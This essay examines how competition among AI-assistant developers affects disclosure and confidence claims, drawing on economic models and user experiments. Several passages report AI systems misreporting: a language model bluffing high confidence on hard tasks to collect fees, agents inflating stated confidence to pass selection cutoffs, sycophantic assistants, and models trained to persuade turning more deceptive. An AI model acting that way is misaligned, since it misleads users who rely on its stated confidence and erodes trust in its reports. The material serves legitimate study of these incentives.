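For everyday error rates, disclosure probably hurts a developer more than silence does, because a developer that never publishes how often its assistant misreads a contract is unlikely to be punished for it. For serious incidents, silence may hurt more. If so, a rival's evidence would make a developer less candid about ordinary mistakes and more candid about dangerous ones, at least where both developers have evidence about the same fact.

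### When each assistant reports on itself

Two assistants that report on themselves usually give evidence about different facts. If they fail independently, the user learns nothing about assistant 1 from a good score for assistant 2. Developer 1 then can't expect its rival's evidence to improve the user's opinion of a silent assistant, so the mechanism behind strategic substitutes is missing. The result for free messages still holds, because each developer still wants the user to think as well as possible of its own assistant, and so uses the threshold it would use alone. Dearden, Goldbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Competitive Disclosure of Multiple Product Attributes*, similarly find that two firms reveal everything about their own products if disclosure is free and only some of it if disclosure is costly.

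If the assistants tend to fail at the same tasks, perhaps because they run on the same underlying model, one developer's good results improve the user's opinion of both. A developer might then wait and let its rival pay for testing. But good results would also make the rival more attractive, a drawback of waiting that Kartik and colleagues do not model.

When disclosure is costly, rivalry can also reduce it by limiting how much a firm earns from disclosing. In the model of Levin and colleagues, two firms sell products that differ in quality and suit different tastes. Each firm privately knows its own product's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When one firm proves that its quality is high, the other cuts its price, which limits what the first firm gains. A single owner of both firms would raise both prices instead. If disclosing costs 0.05, a tenth of what each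 rival earns when the two are evenly matched, rivals disclose only qualities above 0.33, while a single owner discloses the quality of its better product whenever that quality is above 0.20.

Rivals therefore provide less information than a merged owner, but their customers are still much better off. With the basic product value from Levin and colleagues' illustration, buyers keep about 1.25 on average under rivalry and 0.25 under a merged owner, because rivals charge about half as much. Full disclosure instead of none would add only about 0.01 to either figure.

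Other models of firms reporting on themselves also find that competition reduces disclosure. *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* finds that two competing firms reveal less than a monopolist. Cheong and Kim (2004), in *Costly Information Disclosure in Oligopoly*, find that disclosure vanishes as the number of firms grows, however small the cost of disclosing. In *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition* (2011), both firms can stay silent even when disclosing costs very little, though this is partly because buyers can learn about quality from prices.

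Free assistants are different, since no price war can wipe out the gains from disclosure. In the earlier market, half the users are captive and half are choosy. Suppose each assistant has a 0.2 chance of being reliable for everyone and otherwise fails everyone. A lone developer that proves its assistant reliable gains the choosy half of the market, or 0.50. With one rival, the gain rises to 0.70, because the proof also attracts captive users who might have gone to the rival. In this unpublished calculation, the gain is above 0.50 with two to eight assistants and below it with nine or more, so in a small market rivals have more to gain from disclosure than a lone developer would.

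Users can benefit from competition even in a market with many developers. Suppose disclosure costs 45% of the market's value. A lone developer with a reliable assistant would pay this, while ten competing developers would each sometimes hide a good result. Users would still see at least one good result 88% of the time with ten developers, compared with 20% with one.

The four-grade argument assumes that everyone agrees which assistant is best. If one assistant suits lawyers and another suits programmers, no result will appeal to every user, and a lone developer may prefer to avoid unravelling by keeping its assistant's strengths vague. Janssen and Teteryanikova argue in *Horizontal Product Differentiation* that competition restores unravelling in such markets.

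### Do people read silence as bad news?

All of this assumes that users draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin and colleagues tested whether people do so in an experiment with 324 participants, who played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer the guess was to the secret number, and senders earned more the higher the guess was. In theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing.

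Senders reported about 95% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s. They gained by hiding a 2 because receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. When receivers got no feedback, their average guess after silence was about 2.25. They knew that senders rarely reported a 1 but underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a silent sender was hiding a middling number. Some participants who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

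Experience helped only if it came with prompt feedback. In a version of the experiment where participants learned the true number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and by the end behaviour had converged on the theoretical prediction. Taking turns as sender and receiver had little effect without feedback, and a late summary of how often senders had reported each number didn't bring behaviour fully into line with the theory.

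Evidence from real markets is consistent with this, though costs and other motives make it harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues cite studies showing that film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics, and that audiences don't fully allow for it. Lower-ranked business schools are less likely to display their rankings. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a scorecard.

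Trusting users, who take every silent assistant to be average, make silence more common, but they don't make competition harmful in the four-grade example. Developers whose assistants are 20% or 40% reliable stay silent whether or not they have a rival. A captive user then has a 50% chance of getting her task done correctly with one assistant and about 61% with two, slightly below the 62.5% she would get from two if she read silence correctly.

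The users harmed most are those who would be better off without an assistant. Suppose a user's outside option is as good as an assistant that is 45% reliable. She uses a silent assistant because she expects it to be 50% reliable, but silent assistants average only 30%. She makes this mistake half the time with a single assistant and a quarter of the time with two, because with two she chooses a silent assistant only when neither developer has a good score to publish.

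The experiment suggests that users will be most sceptical of silence about tasks where they quickly find out what the developer was hiding. A programmer can often run an assistant's code and see at once whether it works. The woman with the contracts may not learn about a missed clause until a dispute years later, and by then she is unlikely to connect it with a score the developer never published.

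## Confidence claims that cannot be checked in advance

The developers in the last section could hide a test result but could not fake one. In conversation, nothing stops an assistant from stating 90% confidence in an answer that has a 20% chance of being right. The user finds out only after she has relied on the answer, if at all. So the worry here is that competition will lead assistants to overstate their confidence rather than stay silent.

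A rival can make users worse off in this way only if a lone assistant's claims carry some information or users believe claims they shouldn't.

### One assistant with a reputation to protect

Arghal and colleagues study a user who faces a series of tasks. She can do a task herself, which always works but costs her effort *e*, or pay an assistant a smaller fee *c*, in which case the task may fail. A completed task is worth *r* to her. Doing it herself leaves her with *r* − *e*, and delegating leaves her with *r* times the chance of success, minus *c*. She should therefore delegate if the chance of success is at least

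1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

If a checked contract is worth $100 to her, checking it herself takes $60 of her time, and the assistant charges $10, the threshold is 0.5.

Each task is either easy or hard for the assistant, and only the assistant can tell which. It then claims either high or low confidence. Some assistants are honest. The rest are strategic and try to collect as many fees as possible, which they earn whether or not they succeed. The user doesn't know whether the assistant is honest or how able it is, and she sees a result only if she delegates the task.

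Suppose assistants succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 30% of tasks are easy. If strategic assistants always claim high confidence, the user can still act on that claim if at least 43% of assistants are honest. Below that share, assistants that claim high confidence succeed less than half the time, and the user does better to check her contracts herself.

Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic assistants never report honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute any failure after a confident claim to bad luck. An assistant could then bluff without penalty by claiming high confidence on a hard task, so it would start doing so.

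How often the assistant bluffs depends on how a failure affects its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to forgive one failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would drive her away, a bluff earns today's fee for certain but has an 80% chance of losing tomorrow's. The assistant then bluffs every time if it values today's fee at more than 0.8 times tomorrow's, and only some of the time if it is more patient. Patient assistants bluff more often when the user trusts them more, because a trusting user is more likely to blame a failure on luck.

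An assistant can also gain by understating its confidence, but only if the user thinks honest assistants are a minority. She may then take low stated confidence as a better sign of a reliable answer than high stated confidence. A strategic assistant exploits this by understating its confidence on easy tasks and overstating it on some hard ones.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the assistant's place. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so that false claims would reflect its incentives and not poor self-knowledge. The 56% rate of bluffing mentioned in the first section is the average over 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee. The model rarely understated its confidence, claiming high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks. Where the theory predicts constant bluffing, the model bluffed 72% of the time. This seems to be because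 it estimated that a confident claim would win the task only 68% of the time, when such a claim always would have.

The researchers also gave the model real mathematics questions without telling it its chances of answering correctly. When asked directly for its confidence, it stated 82% on average and was right 73% of the time. When its stated confidence determined whether the user would delegate, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 10 percentage points to 19. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% inside it, a difference users could not have detected from the stated confidence alone.

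Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much the bluffing in the first experiment would hurt users. A user who takes every claim at face value loses 68% of what she would gain from delegating to an honest assistant. Even a user who knows exactly how often the assistant bluffs still suffers 71% of that loss, because the claims no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. She keeps about 52% of the possible gain, compared with 32% for the trusting user. These figures describe one model facing a simulated user over two rounds, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

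If every assistant is strategic, a trusting user does worse than she would with no assistant, unless at least 64% of assistants are the more able type. The persuasion model in the first section excluded trusting users.

### What a rival would change

The game has only one assistant. Adding a rival would have conflicting effects. An assistant would gain less by bluffing, because the rival may be claiming high confidence too. It would also lose more by failing, because a user who would have forgiven a lone assistant could switch. But it would lose more by admitting doubt as well, because a user who would otherwise have done the work herself could go to the rival and may decide to stay with it.

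A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, compares these effects. It uses the numbers above and adds an identical rival that always claims high confidence. The user chooses at random between equally confident assistants and returns the next day to the one with the better record. The rival succeeds at 41% of its tasks.

Suppose the assistant gets a hard task. If it bluffs, it has a 50% chance of earning today's fee and about a 40% chance of earning tomorrow's. If it admits doubt, it loses today's fee, and its chance of earning tomorrow's depends on how the user interprets the admission. A user who correctly infers that only an honest assistant would admit doubt here is certain to come back. A user who gives no credit for the admission comes back only if the rival fails, which happens 59% of the time.

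| | The assistant bluffs if today's fee is worth more than |
|---|---|
| No rival, user forgives one failure | nothing (it always bluffs) |
| No rival, one failure drives the user away | 0.80 of tomorrow's fee |
| Rival, user credits an admission of doubt | 1.21 of tomorrow's fee |
| Rival, user gives no credit for it | 0.39 of tomorrow's fee |

If users would forgive a lone assistant's failure, adding a rival reduces bluffing whether or not users reward admissions of doubt. If a single failure would ruin the lone assistant, adding a rival reduces bluffing when users reward such admissions and increases it when they don't. The effect of competition on bluffing may therefore depend mainly on how people react to an assistant that says it is unsure.

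*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with competing agents. Six language-model agents each found material to answer a web query, and the two that stated the most confidence in their material advanced to the next stage. The researchers fixed the material in advance and changed only the payoffs. When the payoff depended only on advancing, stated confidence was 22 percentage points higher than under a neutral request, and 96% of the eligible agents raised their claims past the cutoff. A ranking by stated confidence is of little use if nearly every agent can qualify by raising its claim. But the experiment had no condition with a single agent, and the lone model in the Confidence Game also overstated heavily. The experiment therefore shows that agents inflate their claims when those claims decide who is selected, but not that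 rivals inflate more than a lone assistant would.

### Many platforms against one

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) directly compare competition with a single provider in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*. In their model, an agent acting for the user collects one recommendation from each of several platforms and picks one. The platforms describe the items they recommend, not their own reliability, and they can exaggerate how well an item suits the user. She finds out how well an item suits her only if she takes it. Her agent records how much each platform has exaggerated in the past and subtracts that amount from the platform's next claim. An assistant's stated confidence in an answer is similar, but not equivalent, to a platform's description of an item.

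Zheng and colleagues split the change in welfare from leaving the original platform into two parts:

change in welfare = gain − distortion.

The *gain* is how much better the user would do by choosing among all the platforms if every description were accurate. The *distortion* is how much she loses because the descriptions are inaccurate. Competition leaves her worse off than a single assistant would whenever the distortion is larger than the gain.

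If the user's agent keeps no record, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum, because a platform that claimed less would lose users. The agent then cannot tell the platforms apart and picks at random, so the user gets the average quality of all the platforms. This leaves her worse off if her original platform was better than average.

A record helps, but it takes time to build. Suppose there are ten platforms. One offers items worth 1, the original platform's items are worth 0.5, and the other eight offer items worth nothing. All ten claim to be worth 1. The agent corrects its record of a platform fully after one purchase. Zheng and colleagues prove that over the first five choices the user's average welfare is at most

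2 × (1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.3.

By the fifth choice, the agent can have exposed at most four of the eight worthless platforms, so at least four others still look as good as the best one. A tighter version of the same bound limits her payoff to 0.22. This is harm in the strict sense, because she would have had 0.5 by staying where she was. The shortfall is even larger by the merged-owner benchmark. Platforms in this model earn more when users receive more valuable items, so a single owner of all ten would want her to find the item worth 1.

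Part of the loss comes from the agent's rule, which keeps it trying untested platforms even after it has found the best one, because their claims are just as high. An agent that stopped at the best platform would average 0.34 over five choices and would be ahead of the original platform by the ninth choice. The agent also starts with no record of the original platform, although the user has presumably used it for some time. A user who drew correct inferences would see that she can learn nothing from ten identical claims, and she would leave only if she expected the search to be worthwhile. The harm therefore falls on people who believe each claim until experience contradicts it.

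Zheng and colleagues also prove a general limit on the distortion. With *n* platforms and *T* choices, it is at most

*n*Ψ/*T* + δ/(2ν).

Here ν measures how random the agent's choices are, δ is the most that any platform's exaggeration varies over time, and Ψ depends on ν and on how quickly the agent updates its records. In the main simulations, ν is 0.1 and Ψ is about 13.4. With ten platforms, the first term falls below 0.1 only after about 1,340 choices. With twenty, it takes twice as many, because each platform needs its own record and the user tests only one at a time.

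This is the opposite of the pattern for claims that users can compare in advance, where more rivals generally led to more disclosure. When users can check claims only through experience, they have to learn how honest each additional rival is.

The second term shows that exaggeration does lasting damage when its size varies. A platform that always exaggerates by the same amount has a δ of zero, because the agent learns to subtract the excess. If the exaggeration varies by as much as 0.2, the second term reaches 1 and the formula no longer provides any guarantee. For the same reason, an assistant that always overstates its confidence by 20 points may be less harmful to a regular user than one that overstates it by 40 points on some tasks and not at all on others.

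The formula gives a worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. In one simulated market, the formula guaranteed that users would be ahead after 1,465 choices, but they were already ahead after 128.

Zheng and colleagues simulated two broader markets, each with 128 users and, in the results below, 16 platforms. In the synthetic market, users and platforms had randomly generated interests. For the other, they sorted 2,048 Amazon listings for musical instruments into invented platforms and valued each item by how closely its text matched the user's query. The table gives average welfare relative to the original platform after 4,096 choices, on a scale where the best possible item is worth 1.

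| | No record of past exaggeration | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic market, platforms always claim the maximum | −0.062 | +0.030 |
| Synthetic market, platforms learn what pays | −0.039 | +0.048 |
| Amazon market, platforms always claim the maximum | −0.016 | −0.009 |
| Amazon market, platforms learn what pays | −0.014 | −0.008 |

In the synthetic market, competition harmed users whose agents took descriptions at face value and helped those whose agents kept a record. The record helped even when every platform kept claiming the maximum, so users benefited without any platform becoming more honest. But when platforms learned which claims worked, about a third of users ended up worse off than on their original platform, and the average user was still behind after 64 choices.

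The Amazon result is weak evidence about candour, because users would have been worse off even with perfectly accurate descriptions. When a record was kept and the platforms learned, exaggeration reduced users' benefit by only about 0.001. The platforms were so alike that a wider selection helped users very little, and the randomness in the agent's choices outweighed that gain. When the researchers made the choices less random, the average became slightly positive, though not distinguishable from zero. It was also positive when they valued items with a model trained on customers' ratings.

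Someone choosing among three AI assistants has to build far fewer records than an agent facing 16 platforms. How quickly she learns whether an answer was right matters more, so programmers are again better protected than the woman with the contracts.

### When a false claim has a price

Platforms in that model lose only future credibility when they exaggerate. Sanesi and Vaccari instead assume that lying directly harms the source, for example through a legal penalty, and that the harm grows with the size of the lie. In their model, two sources know the same fact and want the user to make opposite decisions. They compare the mistakes she makes with one source and with two, which gives the condition mentioned earlier, that an opposed source helps if lying harms that source enough.

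Suppose a lone source wants a user to adopt a tool. It lies when the truth is slightly unfavourable, because a small lie carries little penalty. In a symmetric example from the paper, the facts follow a bell curve centred on the point where she is indifferent. She wrongly adopts whenever the facts fall short of that point by less than 0.39 standard deviations, which happens about 15% of the time. An opposed source prevents some of these mistakes, but it also talks her out of adopting in some cases where she should. If the two sources are evenly matched, she gains on balance. As the penalty for lying rises for the opposed source, its own distortions disappear, but its presence still restrains the other source.

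A sufficiently sceptical user, however, would do better without competition. She can learn nearly everything from a lone source by acting only on claims so extreme that they would not be worth faking. Sanesi and Vaccari set this case aside by applying a common rule for choosing among equilibria, which selects the least informative outcome for the lone source. Their argument for competition therefore depends partly on assuming that a user with only one source is rather gullible.

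The model's condition is hard to meet in conversation, because an unfounded claim of 90% confidence about a contract does a developer very little harm unless somebody traces a later loss back to it. The model also requires both sources to make claims about the same fact. Two assistants that each rate their own answers are making claims about different facts, so neither exposes the other's overstatement. The model fits better when a user shows one assistant's answer to another and asks whether it is right.

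In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) tested a game of this kind with 192 students. In each of 30 rounds, two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender earned 800 extra points if the guess was "positive", and the other earned the same if it was "negative". A sender could report any number but lost about 8 points for each unit of exaggeration, so no sender could gain from a lie of more than 96 units. In one version of the game only one sender reported, and in the other both did.

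| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Wrong guesses | 27.8% | 26.0% |

The second sender neither harmed the decision-makers nor significantly improved their decisions. Each sender spent about as much on lying as a lone sender did, so total spending on lies roughly doubled and the group as a whole ended up worse off. When the two reports pointed in opposite directions, the decision-makers guessed each way about half the time, as if the reports had cancelled out. They also showed little of the scepticism that could make a lone sender informative, which would have meant ignoring any positive report below 96. They accepted about four in five of all positive reports.

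A second sender did improve decisions in the Arizona experiment described earlier, where senders could not lie. The designs also differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit of a second sender depends on commitment.

The strongest laboratory evidence for harm comes from an experiment by Agranov and colleagues (2023), which Albertazzi and colleagues summarise. Each seller privately knew the quality of its own product and paid a cost for lying about it. Competing sellers lied more often than lone ones, buyers became more credulous, and both sides were worse off than without competition. Because each seller reported only on itself, the experiment is closer to the market for AI assistants than a contest between two sources who know the same fact. None of the models above predicts that competition makes buyers more credulous. If people who can choose among several assistants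 also trust each one's claims more, competition could harm them even if no developer stays silent.

### Scoring the claims

Honest probabilities are easier to obtain if somebody scores them afterwards. The *Brier score* penalizes a stated probability by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An assistant whose true chance of success is *p* raises its average penalty by (*r* − *p*)² if it states *r* instead, so it does best by stating *p*. A scoring method under which honesty gives the best average score is called a *proper scoring rule*.

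The rule stops working when the same statement also decides who gets the task. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, give an example in which a user wants to approve any assistant whose chance of success is at least 0.4. Approval is worth 0.09 to the assistant, in units of the Brier penalty. Overstating its chance by 0.3 adds 0.3², or 0.09, to its expected penalty, so the assistant gains from any smaller overstatement that wins approval. If the user approves every assistant that claims at least 0.4, all those with a true chance above 0.1 will claim enough to be approved.

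They fix this by raising the bar to 0.7. An assistant with a true chance of exactly 0.4 then just breaks even by claiming 0.7. Only assistants with better chances find the claim worthwhile, so the user approves exactly the assistants she wanted. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a suitable bar exists for every strictly proper score, provided that approval isn't worth too much to the assistant. The bar needn't be a sharp cutoff. In the example, the chance of approval could rise steadily from zero at a claim of 0.55 to certainty at 0.7, but a much gentler slope would let some of the wrong assistants through.

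The repair corrects the user's decision but does not make the assistant's claims honest. A stated confidence of 0.7 can now mean anything between 0.4 and 0.7, which is a problem if the user also relies on the figure to decide how carefully to check the answer. To set the threshold correctly, she also has to know how much the assistant values approval.

A rival adds a further problem because its claim becomes the bar to clear. Suppose one assistant has a 60% chance of success and its rival honestly states 62%. By claiming 63%, the first assistant adds only 0.0009 to its expected penalty and wins the task. Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite penalty removes this incentive in every case. The added penalty shrinks with the square of the overstatement, while the reward for exceeding the rival's claim stays the same. A raised bar that works for a user deciding whether to rely on one assistant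 therefore doesn't solve the problem for a user choosing between two.

In their experiment, adding a proper score on its own, in the form of a Brier penalty, cut the average inflation from 22 percentage points to 7, but 52% of the eligible agents still claimed enough to cross the cutoff. When the researchers gave the agents a tool that calculated the payoff from each possible claim, 75% crossed the cutoff.

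A platform can restore honesty by charging each selected agent exactly what selection is worth to it, so that only the accuracy score influences its claim. Zhou and colleagues take this simple compensation scheme from earlier work by Craig Boutilier and add two payments to create Audited Pivot Scoring. Each agent pays for the loss its selection causes the others and receives credit for the value it actually delivers. The platform checks a random sample of outcomes, including those of agents it didn't select. In theory, honesty is the best policy under both schemes. In the experiment with the payoff tool, the share of agents crossing the cutoff fell from 75% to 2.1% with simple compensation and 0.8% with the audited scheme.

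Both schemes depend on the platform knowing what selection is worth. In simulations where its estimate was off by 5%, simple compensation produced the same selection as honest claims only about 15% of the time, and the audited scheme did so 46.5% of the time. The variance of the payments was also 15 to 30 times as high when the platform audited one outcome in ten as when it audited every outcome.

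A company that routes its employees' questions among several assistants and pays for each answer might be able to run such a scheme, because it controls the payments and could check a sample of the answers. It would still need to find out whether those answers were right, which for questions about contracts could mean paying a lawyer to reread the contracts. An individual choosing a subscription can't run the scheme, because the developer keeps her fee and perhaps her business for years, and nobody is in a position to charge the developer for either.

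## How users respond to admitted uncertainty

A subscriber can't audit her assistant or penalise it for overclaiming, but she can leave. The argument against competition assumes that she will leave if the assistant is candid about its reliability. So far, that assumption has depended on how many users we suppose can't switch. Experiments with real people test parts of it.

The experiments measure four responses that are easy to confuse. A user may *trust* an answer, meaning that she believes it, or *rely* on it, meaning that she acts on it without checking. She may also *like* the assistant, or *choose* it over a rival or return to it later. The woman with the contracts might reread one because her assistant sounded unsure, find this irritating, and still renew her subscription because the warning was useful. Developers compete for choices and renewals, so they lose users when an assistant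 admits doubt only if the admission makes people less likely to choose it or renew.

### Confident wording and reliance

People rely heavily on confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave hard geography questions to 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, in English and in their other language. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. People tend to rely even more on replies that state an answer without mentioning confidence. An assistant can therefore gain as much reliance by leaving out its doubts as by claiming to be certain.

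Rathi and colleagues also measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong. They had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and express their confidence in words. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama models' strongly worded answers were wrong 39% and 49% of the time, and were about as accurate as their hedged ones. Combining these error rates with the reliance rates gives an estimate that users would wrongly rely on about 7% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English and 12% in Japanese.

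These models date from 2024, and today's assistants make fewer mistakes, but as *ConfidenceBench* showed, a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

Showing an assistant's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the less certain words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

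| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Individual words | 73% | no significant change | 65% |

Word-by-word shading made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each reasoning step made them check less, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Scores for whole answers and for reasoning steps lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Their confidence in the AI's answers and the trust in the system they reported afterwards hardly changed.

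Displaying doubt did not measurably reduce users' trust in the assistants, which is some evidence against the premise that candour loses users. The researchers deliberately kept confidence scores that were too high for wrong answers. More accurate scores might have helped people more, but might also have worried them more.

### When people see the results

Confident wording should stop persuading users once they learn that an assistant's answers are wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI, that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued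 for the wrong one.

| | Followed the reliable assistant | Followed the unreliable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people found the good and bad assistants about equally persuasive, but those who received feedback learned to ignore the bad one. Reliance tended to start high and fall only after people saw mistakes, so a good record mostly preserved trust that the assistant already had. An assistant therefore has little to gain from admitting doubt early, because a new user already trusts it and the admission gives her a reason to trust it less before she has seen any benefit from the warning.

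Users can also learn to correct for an assistant that overstates its confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right using only its stated confidence, and found out the truth after each of 50 trials. One version of the AI was so overconfident that people did best by believing it only when its confidence was above 75%. At first they judged it correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. By the last ten trials they were right 87% of the time, and the share of wrong answers they accepted had fallen from 62% to 19%. People who had an underconfident AI learned just as well, improving from 62% to 88%.

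This supports the earlier point that steady exaggeration does less damage than exaggeration that varies. It also suggests that an assistant that understates its confidence needn't be at a permanent disadvantage, as long as users find out how often it was right. However, when the AI was more often right the *less* confident it claimed to be, 44% of participants never learned this pattern.

Users are unlikely to get fifty immediate corrections in ordinary use, and for work like checking contracts they may get none. Neither experiment offered people a rival to switch to, so both show how reliance changes but not whether users would have left.

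### Annoyance without departure

Declining to answer is the most direct way to admit uncertainty, and people dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans an AI's replies to 18 questions. Depending on the group, the AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, with or without explaining why. Half of the answers it gave were false.

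Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. When refusals were rare, explaining them, for example by saying that the AI had found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9. When refusals were frequent, explanations made no significant difference.

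Despite this annoyance, participants gave the AI about the same average rating at the end whether or not it had refused. The rating combined 13 items covering its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and whether participants intended to use it in future. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty differed, rating the AI that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the ones that did. A developer might lose some of these users by being candid, but keep most of the others.

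The average combines all 13 items, so it could hide a small change in willingness to return. Each participant also saw only one system, and someone who accepts a refusal when she has no alternative might behave differently when a competing assistant is available.

Nahar and colleagues also found that people rated the answers from systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from a system that never refused. People were right not to rate them higher, because half of the answers from each system were false. A rival can increase bluffing when users don't reward admissions of doubt, but this experiment didn't test whether users would reward refusals that made the remaining answers more accurate. An assistant that refused only when it was likely to be wrong would give better answers the rest of the time, and users might eventually notice.

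### People prefer agreement

Better evidence that people return to an assistant that serves them badly comes from research on flattery. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The AI endorsed what some of them had done and disapproved of what others had done.

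Participants who talked to the sycophantic AI were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to make amends than the other group. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more, and put their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to keep using the product.

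This study is limited as evidence about candour. It varied whether the AI took the user's side, not how sure the AI claimed to be, and an assistant can disagree with complete confidence or flatter someone while admitting doubt. The comparison AI disapproved of the user's behaviour, which is harsher than admitting it might be wrong. Participants reported what they intended to do, and each encountered only one kind of AI, so they could not compare the two.

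In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations about personal matters with three unlabelled assistants, in random order. One assistant was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged their views. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

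Some developers may choose not to flatter even when most users prefer flattery. Suppose, as a rough upper limit, that the other 45.4% would choose any non-sycophantic assistant over a sycophantic one. If there are two developers and one flatters, the other gets 50% of users by flattering too and 45% by refusing, so both flatter. If there are three and two flatter, the third gets 33% by joining them and 45% by refusing. As in the drug-company game, adding a third competitor can be enough to keep every developer from flattering. Competition would cause harm here only if a lone developer were also less inclined to flatter than two rivals, which neither study tests.

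Neither study told participants whether the advice they got was good. No published experiment appears to have let people use a candid assistant and a confident one, see how each one's answers turned out, and then choose which to keep. Jones and colleagues showed people outcomes but gave them no choice of assistant, while Ibrahim and colleagues gave people a choice but didn't show them outcomes. Market data don't fill the gap, because Lisa's figures show that many subscribers leave within a year but not whether an admission of doubt contributed.

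Some evidence therefore supports the premise that candour loses users, if candour means disagreeing with people about their own conduct. When an assistant admits it may be wrong, the evidence shows that users get irritated, but most keep their goodwill towards the assistant as a whole.

### Models trained to win over an audience

People's preferences can also shape a model directly if its developer trains it on their choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three settings: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about the news. Each setting had 1,024 training cases. For each case, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred.

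El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* teaches a model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback* does the same and also teaches the model to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on new cases, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. In the sales rows, "deceptive" means that a message misrepresents the product, and in the other rows it means that a message contains disinformation.

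| | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a model trained to sell a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention. People shown pairs of Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the simulated audience seems to be a fair guide to real buyers.

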